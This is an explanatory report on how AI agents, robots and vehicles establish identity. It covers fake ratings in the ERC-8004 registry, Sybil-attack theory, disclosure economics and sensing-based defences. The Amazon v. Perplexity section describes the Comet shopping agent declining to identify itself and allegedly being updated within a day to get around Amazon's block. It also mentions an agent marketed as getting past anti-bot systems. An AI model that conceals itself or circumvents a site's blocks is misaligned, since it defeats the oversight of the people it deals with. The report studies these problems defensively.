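ERC-8004 is relatively easy to study because its registrations are public. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in January and February 2026 until 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents. Only roughly 7% had a valid file that listed at least one service (3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). The abstract calls these services live, but they counted the services that agents declared, so the share that worked may be lower.

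Fifty-three percent of the agents on Ethereum had no file. Many of the descriptions were near copies. The 98,702 agents with a usable description shared 14,530 distinct texts, and the 50 most common covered 77.3% of those agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little activity.

Idle entries can have honest explanations. An operator may reserve a name before its agent is ready, and a platform may register agents for its customers. One account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to different accounts. Counting owners on the day of registration would have made those customers look like a single operator.

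The ratings are more troubling because an owner can rate its own agent by opening another account. The proposal's text has agents authorise each reviewer in advance, but the deployed contracts accept ratings from any account except those of the agent's owner and its authorised operators. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

To look for Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's account first got its money. They flagged reviewers whose accounts led back to the same source:

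| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Shared funding is indirect evidence, because unrelated people can get their first coins from the same source, such as an exchange. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, giving each one the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than customers leaving reviews.

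Fake ratings are cheap enough to make the average score almost meaningless. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, which would cost about one cent on Base. The median agent that Xiong and colleagues examined needed only one more rating. Using the median score instead of the average would stop a single extreme rating from determining the result, but an owner who can open accounts freely can supply more than half of the ratings.

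The median agent on Base had received only about $0.70 in payments. The study didn't test whether fake ratings caused anyone to lose money. The validation registry, which might have given buyers better evidence, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

### When a seller is not in the registry

As long as registration is voluntary, a missing entry is weak evidence against a seller. Harbour Linen may never have registered, or may be listed in a different registry. The ANS draft allows several registration authorities, each with its own log, and also lets companies run private registries that outsiders can't search.

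A buyer whose search returns no entry has no proof that none exists. The proofs in the draft show that an entry is present or that the log has only been added to, but not that an entry is absent, so the buyer has to trust whoever answered its search.

A revoked entry is more useful than a missing one because it stays in the log and shows the buyer that a registration existed and ended. But Harbour Linen may only have replaced version 2.1.0 with version 2.2.0, so the buyer should look for a newer entry before deciding not to buy.

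### Why one operator can look like many

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur considered a network whose members know each other only through messages. One computer can send messages under any number of names, so members need other evidence that two names belong to different parties. If no central authority vouches for the names, members can test them directly or rely on each other's recommendations.

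A direct test might give every name a hard calculation to finish within a minute. This limits an attacker, since one computer can only do so much in that time. But the weakest honest member must be able to pass, so an attacker with ten times that member's computing power can pass under ten names. All the names must also take the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer to pass under one name after another, without limit.

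Recommendations have a similar weakness. If the hotel accepts any seller recommended by three sellers it already accepts, an attacker needs to get only three names accepted. Those three can then recommend as many others as the attacker likes.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all members have nearly equal resources and coordinate their tests. AI agents are far from meeting those assumptions, since one operator may rent a single server while another owns several data centres. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that methods for proving that someone is a unique person, such as iris or face scans, have no equivalent for software. It suggests that uniqueness could rest on a fingerprint of the model, a statement by the operator or a deposit, but finds that no current standard can guarantee that two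 agents are distinct.

A system can depend on a central authority without setting one up. Douceur noted that systems which identify computers by domain name or internet address rely on the organisations that hand these out. ANS does the same. A domain costs money, but its owner can create any number of subdomains for free and register an agent at each. The hotel can allow for this by treating all agents under harbourlinen.example as one seller. If Harbour Linen buys three unrelated domains, the hotel will probably count three sellers, because basic registration doesn't verify who owns them.

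### The price of a new name

An operator can also use different names one after another. A seller that takes payment and sends nothing can return under a new name, leaving its bad reputation behind. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), using a model in which many players meet at random over many rounds and can change their names whenever they like.

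Friedman and Resnick found that players can still mostly cooperate if established players treat every newcomer badly for a while. A cheater that changes its name goes through this again, which makes cheating less attractive, but honest newcomers go through it too. They also proved that when players can change names freely and occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement in a large population can sustain much more cooperation than this one.

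An entry fee could replace the bad treatment. Suppose a seller earns 2 in each round of honest dealing. It can earn 3 by cheating once, after which nobody deals with that name again, but it can return in the next round by paying a fee *f* for a new name. The seller values income in the next round at 0.9 times the same income now (this is its discount factor). Its choices are then worth:

- honest dealing for ever: 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9² × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20
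- cheating now, then returning and dealing honestly: 3 + 0.9 × (20 − *f*) = 21 − 0.9*f*

Cheating does not pay if 20 is at least 21 − 0.9*f*, which means the fee *f* must be at least about 1.11. The same fee deters a seller that plans to cheat in every round. If new names were free, that seller would earn 3 every round, worth 30 in total. If names were permanent, a cheater would earn 3 and then nothing, so the threat of losing future business would deter cheating without a fee.

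Every honest newcomer also pays the 1.11. That is less than 6% of the 20 that a permanent seller expects to earn, but more than half of what an honest agent created for a single sale worth 2 would earn. A small seller that expects to earn 0.1 a round, worth 1 in total, would stay out of the market. Friedman and Resnick identified this as the drawback of fees, which let players trust newcomers but exclude those with little to gain.

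The fee also has to rise with the amount a cheater can take. Suppose a dishonest towel seller can keep the hotel's whole $2,000, while an honest one would make $400 profit on the order. Cheating then brings in an extra $1,600, and the fee has to be about $1,780. An ordinary domain name costs far less, so its price alone would not deter this seller.

Fees work less well against the three matching quotes. Harbour Linen would pay for three names if it expected the extra sales to cover the fees. A fee limits how many names an operator can afford, but the hotel still can't tell which names belong to the same operator.

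### Stakes, hardware and verified principals

A stake is a deposit that an agent forfeits if it cheats. In the example, a stake of 1.11 would deter cheating as well as the fee does. An honest agent would get the stake back on leaving, so it would lose only the use of the money in the meantime. However, someone has to judge whether an agent cheated. If only half of all cheating leads to a forfeit and the rest has no consequences, the stake has to double to about 2.22.

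A wealthy operator can put up many stakes at once. If it can withdraw them quickly, it can also use the same money to back one name after another, much as Douceur's attacker reuses one computer. A registry could hold each stake for some time after the agent's last deal, which would also give cheated buyers time to complain.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting what fake agents can gain, however many there are. Agents set limits on how much trust they extend to one another, and these limits cap the payments the system authorises. If honest agents have extended $100 of trust in total to a group of agents, the operator behind that group can't raise that total by adding a thousand fake members. The protection depends on honest agents being careful about whom they trust.

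Hardware keys tie an identity to a physical device. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and vouches for it, so an operator needs another chip for each new identity. Douceur counted this, too, as relying on a central authority, since everyone has to trust the manufacturer. For AI agents, the number of chips is a poor guide to the number of operators, because a large company can buy thousands and many small operators may share one rented machine.

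Hardware can give better evidence of what an agent is running. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took over TRACE, a specification that uses security features in processors to produce signed records of an agent's software, policies and tool use (ITmedia, *AIエージェントの監査証拠を標準化 特定クラウドに依存しないオープン仕様「TRACE」*, 2026). Such a record could show that Harbour Linen had replaced its model without registering a new version, but not that two agents with different records had the same owner.

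The most direct way to deal with the problem is for an issuer to verify each principal, whether a person or a company, and give it only one identity, so a cheater can't come back under a new one. Friedman and Resnick described a way to do this without exposing the principal to everyone it deals with. The issuer confirms who the applicant is, then signs only one pseudonym for each applicant without seeing it, so it can't tell afterwards which pseudonym belongs to whom.

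A limit of one agent per principal would be impractical, since a hotel chain may have good reasons to run hundreds. A registry could allow any number of agents and record which of them share a principal. Xiong and colleagues recommend something similar for ERC-8004, with a cap on how much influence each principal has over an agent's ratings. The hotel could likewise count all quotes from one verified company as a single quote. Harbour Linen could still set up two subsidiaries and have each send its own quote, so the issuer would also have to check who owns the companies it verifies.

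## Why do agents withhold their identity, and what does silence tell others?

Signatures and registries help a buyer identify only the agents that use them. The hotel's third towel seller uses neither, and quotes a price without declaring anything about itself. How much the hotel should distrust the seller for this depends on how many honest agents do the same and what they gain by it.

### How many agents identify themselves

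*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 30 widely used agents worked at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat assistants that can use tools, five worked mainly through a web browser, and thirteen were platforms on which companies build agents for their own business. For 21 of the 30, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or to third parties, that the agent is an AI.

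They also looked at how the agents present themselves to websites:

- Seven agents had a published, stable user-agent string (the name in the User-Agent header) and published ranges of internet addresses, so a website can check that a request using the name comes from one of the addresses.
- Six used a string like that of Google's Chrome browser and connected from home or local internet addresses, so their visits looked like a person's.
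- One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests, using the general signing method on which Web Bot Auth relies.

Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose that they are AI without documenting it. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They also counted products rather than visits, but if one popular agent makes most of a website's automated visits, its practice matters more to that website than those of the other 29.

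Agents often don't identify themselves for mundane reasons. Platforms for building agents generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent. A browser agent may resemble Chrome because its developer built it on Chromium, the open-source code beneath Chrome, and it may connect from a home IP address because it runs on the user's computer. Other developers avoid recognition on purpose. Browser Use, for instance, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

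Some companies also argue that their agents have no separate identity to declare. Perplexity, an AI search company, has compared its assistants to a human assistant who fetches something for an employer. It uses this comparison to explain why they may ignore robots.txt, the file that lists pages a website's owner wants automated visitors to avoid. On this view, a website should treat the agent's visit as the user's own. But the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* points out that the website cannot verify that a user sent the agent.

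### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows what an agent can gain by going unrecognised. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group EFF filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, explains how the assistant works. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, where AI systems return instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

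Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon's terms also gave Comet little reason to identify itself. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the terms require AI agents to identify themselves but also restrict them to the public parts of the website. An agent that obeyed both rules could look at products but not buy anything through a customer's account.

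In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba argued that a store needs to recognise agents so that it can monitor them and restrict those that harm its customers (Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*). He wrote that Perplexity's Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it didn't let customers add a product to a delivery already on its way. He also cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet and steal users' data. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

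Perplexity answered that Comet's string was much the same as those of other Chromium browsers, such as Microsoft Edge and Brave, and that no law required a different one. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* quotes the company's court brief, which claims that Amazon wanted to block the assistant to force customers "to view its advertisements". When Amazon sued, Perplexity had said that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", The Indian Express reported. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, and EFF added that competition would suffer if website owners could decide which browsing tools people use.

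Amazon and Perplexity largely agree that if Comet had identified itself, Amazon could have blocked it and probably would have. They disagree about whether Amazon should have that choice. Concern about either security or advertising revenue would lead Amazon to block Comet, so the block is poor evidence of which concern mattered more.

Kaba wrote that Amazon detected Comet's undeclared activity in early August 2025, asked Perplexity to identify the assistant, and blocked it when Perplexity refused. He alleged that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the block. If that is right, Comet's silence gave Perplexity time and forced Amazon to keep working out which activity was Comet's.

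### What the court left undecided

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that the complaint accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet out of customers' accounts while the case went on.

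The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, vacated the injunction on 4 August. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court reasoned that "whoever" means a person or company, and that the assistant is a tool. In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

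On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September.

The ruling doesn't give agents a right to conceal themselves. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws for what the assistant does. According to the National Law Review, it also left open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controlled the assistant closely enough to have entered Amazon's servers itself. An agent that runs on its provider's servers and contacts a store directly might therefore fare worse in court.

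The court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. This is awkward for customers because they agreed to terms that require agents to identify themselves, but Perplexity chose the user-agent string. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against those customers.

Amazon then shifted its case towards contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, in which it accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

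Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, on the evening of 20 September. Constantin reports that Amazon objected, among other things, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and had said at launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords. So by Amazon's own account, it recognised and blocked an agent that did not identify itself.

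### Why silence should give a seller away

The hotel differs from Amazon as a receiver because it is willing to buy from an agent and prefers one it can trust. A trustworthy agent can therefore gain by proving who it is.

In what is often called the unravelling argument, economists argue that almost everyone in such a market does better by disclosing than by staying silent. Sanford Grossman made this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

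Suppose that sellers' qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that a buyer who knew a seller's quality would pay exactly that amount. A seller can prove its quality for free or stay silent, but it cannot forge a proof. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If every seller is silent, buyers expect average quality and pay 50.
2. Sellers above 50 can get more by proving their quality, so they do.
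3. The sellers who are still silent now average 25, so buyers pay a silent seller only 25.
4. Sellers between 25 and 50 now gain by proving their quality too.
5. The same thing happens at 12.5, at 6.25 and so on, until only a seller with a quality of 0 has no reason to speak.

Each seller discloses its quality to avoid being mistaken for sellers just below it, so nobody has to require disclosure. In the end, a sceptical buyer can treat silence as proof that a seller is of the lowest quality.

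This works only if a seller with good news can distinguish itself from the rest. At Amazon, the good news is that a visitor is a person, but shoppers do not normally prove it, so Comet could blend in with them by saying nothing. If every human shopper could quickly prove that no program was involved, Amazon could infer from Comet's silence that one was.

### When proof has a cost

Now suppose that proving quality costs a seller 10. When everyone is silent and buyers pay 50, only sellers above 60 gain by proving their quality. Once they do, the remaining silent sellers average 30, so those above 40 also gain by proving theirs. The cut-off keeps falling, to 30, 25, 22.5 and so on, but never below 20.

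A seller with a quality of exactly 20 does equally well either way. If it proves its quality, it receives 20 and pays 10 for the proof, leaving 10. If it stays silent, buyers assume its quality is the average for sellers between 0 and 20, so they pay 10. Every seller below 20 does better by staying silent. In this example the cut-off is always twice the cost of proof, so at a cost of 50 or more no seller would prove its quality.

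Buyers correctly estimate the average quality of silent sellers but misjudge most individual ones. A seller with a quality of 18 gets only 10 for its goods, but it stays silent because proving its quality would leave it with 8.

The software that signs an agent's messages costs little to run, but the agent's operator also has to consider what others may do once they recognise the agent. If Comet had identified itself, it would probably have lost access to customers' accounts, which is most of what makes a shopping assistant useful. Some principals also want privacy, and disclosure takes some of that away even if the seller treats them well.

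### When honest agents have nothing to show

The argument also assumes that every seller has a proof it could show. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), a study of company managers. Investors in his model cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news, so managers with bad news can hide among those with none.

The same thing can happen with the towel sellers. Suppose a quarter of them, good and bad alike, have no proof of their quality, and proof is free for the rest. Sellers who have proof but whose quality is below about 33 will now stay silent. They are a quarter of all sellers, and their average quality is about 17. The sellers without proof are another quarter, and their average is 50. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they pay a silent seller the average of 17 and 50, which is about 33. A seller with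 proof of a quality of 30 therefore earns more by hiding the proof.

If *p* is the share of sellers without proof, the cut-off is

100 × √*p* / (1 + √*p*)

With *p* at 90%, the cut-off is about 49, so buyers would pay a silent seller almost as much as they would if nobody disclosed anything. Staufer and colleagues found that only one product in 30 signed its requests, so agents at the end of 2025 were probably closer to this case than to the one in which everyone has proof.

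### When receivers are too trusting

In the unravelling argument, sellers disclose because buyers punish silence. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people behave this way in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), a laboratory experiment with pairs of players. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the number, and senders earned more the higher the guess was.

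If receivers were perfectly sceptical, only senders with a 1 would have no reason to reveal their number. If everyone stayed silent, the average number would be 3, so senders with a 4 or a 5 would reveal theirs. The average of the remaining numbers would then be 2, so senders with a 3 would reveal theirs too. That would leave an average of 1.5, so senders with a 2 would do the same.

In the experiment, senders tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones. Receivers guessed too high after silence, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' stated beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and senders who expected high guesses withheld more.

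The players were people in a laboratory, so the experiment does not show how sceptical a buying agent would be. An operator can give its agent a rule for silent sellers in advance, which a person making a quick guess does not have. But if the operator sets no rule, the agent may judge a silent seller by its price alone.

A few trusting buyers can have a large effect. Return to the sellers with qualities from 0 to 100 and make proof free for all of them. Suppose that a quarter of buyers pay any silent seller 50, as if silence meant nothing, while the others are properly sceptical. Sellers below 20 will then stay silent. The sceptical buyers pay them 10, and on average a silent seller receives

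0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20

This is the same cut-off as when proof costs 10 and every buyer is sceptical. A careful hotel can protect itself by distrusting sellers who stay silent, but it can't do much on its own to make them disclose, because they can sell to less careful buyers.

### How likely is a silent agent to be hostile?

So far the sellers have differed in quality, but the hotel most fears a hostile seller, one that will take the money and send nothing. What the hotel can infer about hostility from a seller's silence depends mainly on how many honest agents are silent too.

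Suppose that 100 of 1,000 selling agents are hostile and never identify themselves. If 20% of the 900 honest agents identify themselves, 720 honest agents and all 100 hostile ones are silent. The chance that a silent agent is hostile is then 100 in 820, or about 12%. The table repeats the calculation for higher shares of honest agents that identify themselves.

| Honest agents that identify themselves | Silent honest agents | Silent hostile agents | Chance that a silent agent is hostile |
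|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 720 | 100 | 12% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

An agent has a 10% chance of being hostile before the hotel knows whether it has identified itself. At the lowest identification rate in the table, silence barely changes this, and even when half of all honest agents identify themselves, more than four in five silent agents are honest. The chance that a silent agent is hostile rises steeply only when few honest agents stay silent. Seven of the 30 products in the index (23%) had published strings and address ranges, which is near the rate in the table's top row. That is only a rough guide to the agents a hotel would meet, because the index covered widely used products, and most were not sellers.

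The results also depend on the invented figure of 10% for the share of agents that are hostile. If only 1% were hostile and 90% of honest agents identified themselves, a silent agent would have a 9% chance of being hostile instead of 53%.

Hostile agents may also identify themselves. They can buy a domain name, publish a key and sign every message. Suppose half of the 100 hostile agents do this while 90% of honest agents identify themselves. The chance that a silent agent is hostile falls to 36%, and about 6% of the agents that identify themselves are now hostile. If hostile agents identified themselves as often as honest ones, silent agents would be just as likely to be hostile as the rest.

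On a website open to people, silence means even less. Suppose 9,000 human shoppers join the 1,000 agents, and the silent agents pass for people, as Comet reportedly did. Even if 99% of honest agents identify themselves, a visitor that declares nothing has only about a 1% chance of being hostile, because nearly all such visitors are human. A store that blocked every silent visitor would turn away its human customers. The hotel is in a better position, at least in a marketplace where all the sellers are agents.

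### What the hotel can conclude about the third seller

At present, the third seller's silence is weak evidence that it is dishonest. In the top row of the table, it has an 88% chance of being honest. If the towels are worth $2,000 to the hotel and it has to pay in advance, it should pay this seller no more than about $1,760, which is 88% of their value. The limit for a seller the hotel knew nothing about would be only slightly higher, at $1,800.

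The hotel can learn more by asking silent sellers for proof of identity. Many honest sellers are silent only because no buyer has asked, and they will answer a request that takes little effort, such as signing a fresh number with a key published on their company's domain. If two thirds of the 720 silent honest agents can do this and no hostile agent will, 240 honest agents and 100 hostile ones remain silent. The chance that a seller that fails to answer is hostile is then 29%, more than twice what it was before the request, and the hotel's limit for payment in advance drops to about $1,410.

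The request has to be easy for an honest seller to meet. If the hotel asked for a credential that few towel companies have, most honest sellers would fail too, and the hotel would learn little more from a failure than it had from silence.

The hotel's rule for silent sellers also has to change as more agents identify themselves. Once 90% of honest sellers do, the same towels from a silent seller are worth only about $950 to a hotel that pays in advance, even if that seller has not changed its behavior.

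## How can robots and vehicles identify one another by sensing?

A robot may receive a valid identity by radio, see several robots or vehicles nearby, and have to work out which one sent it. A buyer on the web doesn't have this problem because it deals with whoever answers its connection.

Suppose the hotel has ordered towels from Harbour Linen, and a robot at the loading dock is waiting for the delivery. It receives a freshly signed message from "Harbour Linen unit 14", and its camera shows two identical delivery robots outside. The signature proves that the sender holds unit 14's key, but it doesn't show which of the two robots to let in.

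### Matching a broadcast to a body

One way around the problem is to put a visible label on each robot, such as the coloured circular markers described in *Vision-based Multi-MAV Localization with Anonymous Relative Measurements* (2019). But anyone can copy a marker, and a camera can't see it from every angle. Without labels, the receiver has to compare what the sender reports with what it can see:

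1. The sender reports its position, and often its speed and heading.
2. The receiver measures where each body is. A single camera may give only the bearing, which is the direction in which the body appears.
3. The receiver adjusts the reported position for the time the message took to arrive.
4. For each body, it works out how large an error the report would contain if that body had sent it, and how likely such an error is.
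5. It repeats this as the bodies move, until one match is much more likely than the others.

At the loading dock, the positions to the left and right of the door might look like this:

| | First message | Three seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A, as seen by the camera | 1 m left | 4 m left |
| Robot B, as seen by the camera | 1 m right | 1 m right |
| Unit 14's reported position | 0.4 m right | 3.3 m left |
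| Error if A sent the message | 1.4 m | 0.7 m |
| Error if B sent the message | 0.6 m | 4.3 m |

If position errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m, the likelihood of an error of *d* metres is proportional to e^(−*d*²/2). The first message then favours B by about 2.2 to 1. The second favours A by about 8,100 to 1, so together they favour A by about 3,600 to 1.

That calculation treats the two errors as independent, although satellite positioning errors often last for several seconds. Even so, the reported position moved 3.7 m to the left, which is a much better match for A, which moved 3 m, than for B, which stood still. If both robots had driven side by side, their motion would not have distinguished them, but the dock robot could have asked unit 14 to back up a metre.

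Matching is harder when the receiver has only bearings and the sender reports its movement but not its position. The receiver needs to know which body is which to work out their positions, but needs the positions to tell the bodies apart. *Certifiably Optimal Mutual Localization with Anonymous Bearing Measurements* (2022) treats each possible match as a yes-or-no variable and solves for the matches and positions together.

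Connected cars also have to match the messages they receive to the vehicles they sense. Under European standards, they broadcast their position, motion and basic status, and can share what their sensors detect around them. According to *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026), the positions have errors of metres, and busy radio channels delay the messages. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 6 m in a fifth of a second, so a receiver that ignored a delay that long could match the message to the car behind the sender.

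### When the sender has no body

Matching also assumes that the sender is one of the robots or vehicles in view. An attacker can violate this assumption by inventing a robot and reporting the position of someone else's robot.

*Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of drones mapping buildings together. One compromised drone posed as several extra drones, which claimed areas to explore and sent false map data. Honest drones stayed away from the claimed areas or treated them as finished. In simulated offices, eight fake drones that sent random data left 45% of the space unexplored.

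In one defence, a drone used data from an identity only after it had seen a body at the identity's claimed position, or after at least two trusted teammates had reported seeing one there. This worked until the attacker claimed a position for each fake identity 0.3 m from a real drone, where a camera would detect the real drone's body. With four such fakes, a typical honest drone's map still contained 782 false cells (cubes 0.2 m wide), compared with 58 without an attacker. Adding a rule that assigned each body only to the identity with the closest reported position reduced this to 57.

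The rule depends on a small margin. At the drones' top speed of 1.5 m/s, a position that is 0.2 seconds old is off by 0.3 m. The simulation also gave every drone its own exact position. Assignments are permanent, and in one mission a wrong assignment led a drone to reject an honest teammate.

### How a radio signal gives away its source

A radio receiver can measure the directions from which a signal arrives, whereas a camera doesn't show which robot or vehicle is transmitting. *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) uses these direction measurements to detect Sybil attacks.

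Indoors, a signal usually reaches the receiver along several paths, one direct and others reflected by walls or furniture. A receiver that measures the signal's strength in every direction gets a profile with a peak for each path, for example at 40° for the direct path and 60° for a reflection. The profile depends on the transmitter's position and the room. If a robot sends messages under seven names from one antenna, the seven names share a profile because their messages travel along the same paths. Although the robot can write any name and position in a message, it can't control how the walls reflect the signal.

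Measuring direction normally takes an array of antennas that is too bulky for a small robot. In this method, the receiving robot carries two antennas and spins on the spot, and its software combines the readings from different points in the turn as if they came from a large array. The software uses the ratio of the two antennas' readings, and a change in transmission power affects both equally, so an attacker can't disguise its identities by sending each one's messages at a different power.

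The receiver then calculates two numbers for each identity. The first, β, is high if the profile has a peak in the direction of the position that the identity reports. The second, γ, measures how closely the profile matches that of one other identity. The trust weight of identity *i* is

α*ᵢ* = β*ᵢ* × (1 − γ*ᵢ*₁) × (1 − γ*ᵢ*₂) × …

with one factor for every other identity. It is close to 1 for an honest robot and close to 0 for an identity that reports a false direction or shares its profile.

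Suppose there are two honest robots and an attacker with three identities, and the attacker's identities all report positions in its true direction. Each honest robot might have a β of 0.95 and a γ of 0.02 with each of the other four identities, so its weight is 0.95 × 0.98⁴, or about 0.88. Each of the attacker's identities might also have a β of 0.95, but a γ of 0.97 with the other two that share its antenna. Each of the three, including the attacker's real identity, then has a weight of 0.95 × 0.03² × 0.98², or about 0.0008.

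A group can use these weights directly in its decisions. For example, a supply robot might wait at the average position of the robots it serves. If the honest robots are at 0 m and 2 m along a corridor and the attacker's three identities all report 10 m, the plain average is 6.4 m. The weighted average is about 1.01 m, close to the midpoint between the honest robots. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to make a delivery, the robot can ignore any identity with a weight below 0.5.

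### How well direction profiles worked

Gil and colleagues tested the method indoors with small flying robots as receivers and ten wheeled robots as clients. They compared it with a simpler test that looked only at signal strength:

| Attacker | False identities caught, by profile | Honest robots flagged, by profile | False identities caught, by strength | Honest robots flagged, by strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
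| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varying its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

In a delivery test with two real clients and six false ones, a drone that visited every reported position flew 41.78 m on average. With the profile method it flew 12.05 m, close to the 10.91 m it would have flown had it known which clients were real. In another test, two flying robots had to position themselves near their clients. Without protection, they ended up as much as 3.77 m from the best positions, averaged over 12 runs, compared with 0.02 m when they used the weights.

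These were small tests, and each attacker had only one antenna. An attacker with radios in several places could probably give its identities different profiles. The method also benefits from reflections. Indoors, they allowed it to distinguish an honest robot from the attacker even when both were in the same direction. In a chamber that absorbed reflections, it mistook the honest robot for another of the attacker's identities until the two were about 3° apart. At 100 m, 3° is a gap of about 5 m, so the method may struggle with groups of drones flying over open ground.

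### Waiting for more evidence

*On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) argues that this approach can offer only probabilistic guarantees, because noise affects every radio measurement. Later work tries to manage this uncertainty. For example, *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) gives designers a setting to balance how quickly the robots agree against the quality of their agreement.

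*Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, including Gil, 2026) describes a later method in which robots ignore a sender until the evidence in its favour is strong. Each measurement gives the sender a score between 0 and 1. After each one, the receiver updates a range that should contain the sender's true average score, and it trusts the sender only once the whole range is above 0.5. These repeated checks give a fake sender many chances to pass by luck, so the method makes the range wide enough to keep the chance of ever trusting a given fake below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

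Kaminsky and colleagues tested this on five honest wheeled robots that had to agree on a direction, while three malicious robots used nine identities between them. With the limit at 5%, the honest robots trusted no malicious identity in any of 35 trials. They needed about 40 measurements of each sender to classify every sender correctly. The researchers also ran an earlier method, which trusts senders at first and excludes them later, on the same measurements. It let in an average of 70.3 malicious messages per trial, and in every trial it led the robots to a direction outside the range of the honest robots' starting directions.

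The experiment scored senders only by comparing them with one another. A malicious robot with a single identity would have had a profile of its own, so the honest robots would probably have come to trust it. The method also assumes that an attacker is malicious from the start, so it offers no guarantee against a robot that someone hijacks later.

A receiver can look for false identities by comparing the paths that vehicles report, since the false identities of one car tend to move together. Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026), in *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, use this method to find fake cars that simulate a traffic jam. Khan and colleagues write that honest cars in a real traffic jam also move together, which caused false alarms in earlier systems.

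### Ships that do not broadcast

Sensing can also reveal how many vehicles broadcast no identity. Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio, but a crew can switch it off or enter false details. Most of these ships have human crews, so they provide evidence about optional broadcasting but not about how often AI agents choose not to broadcast.

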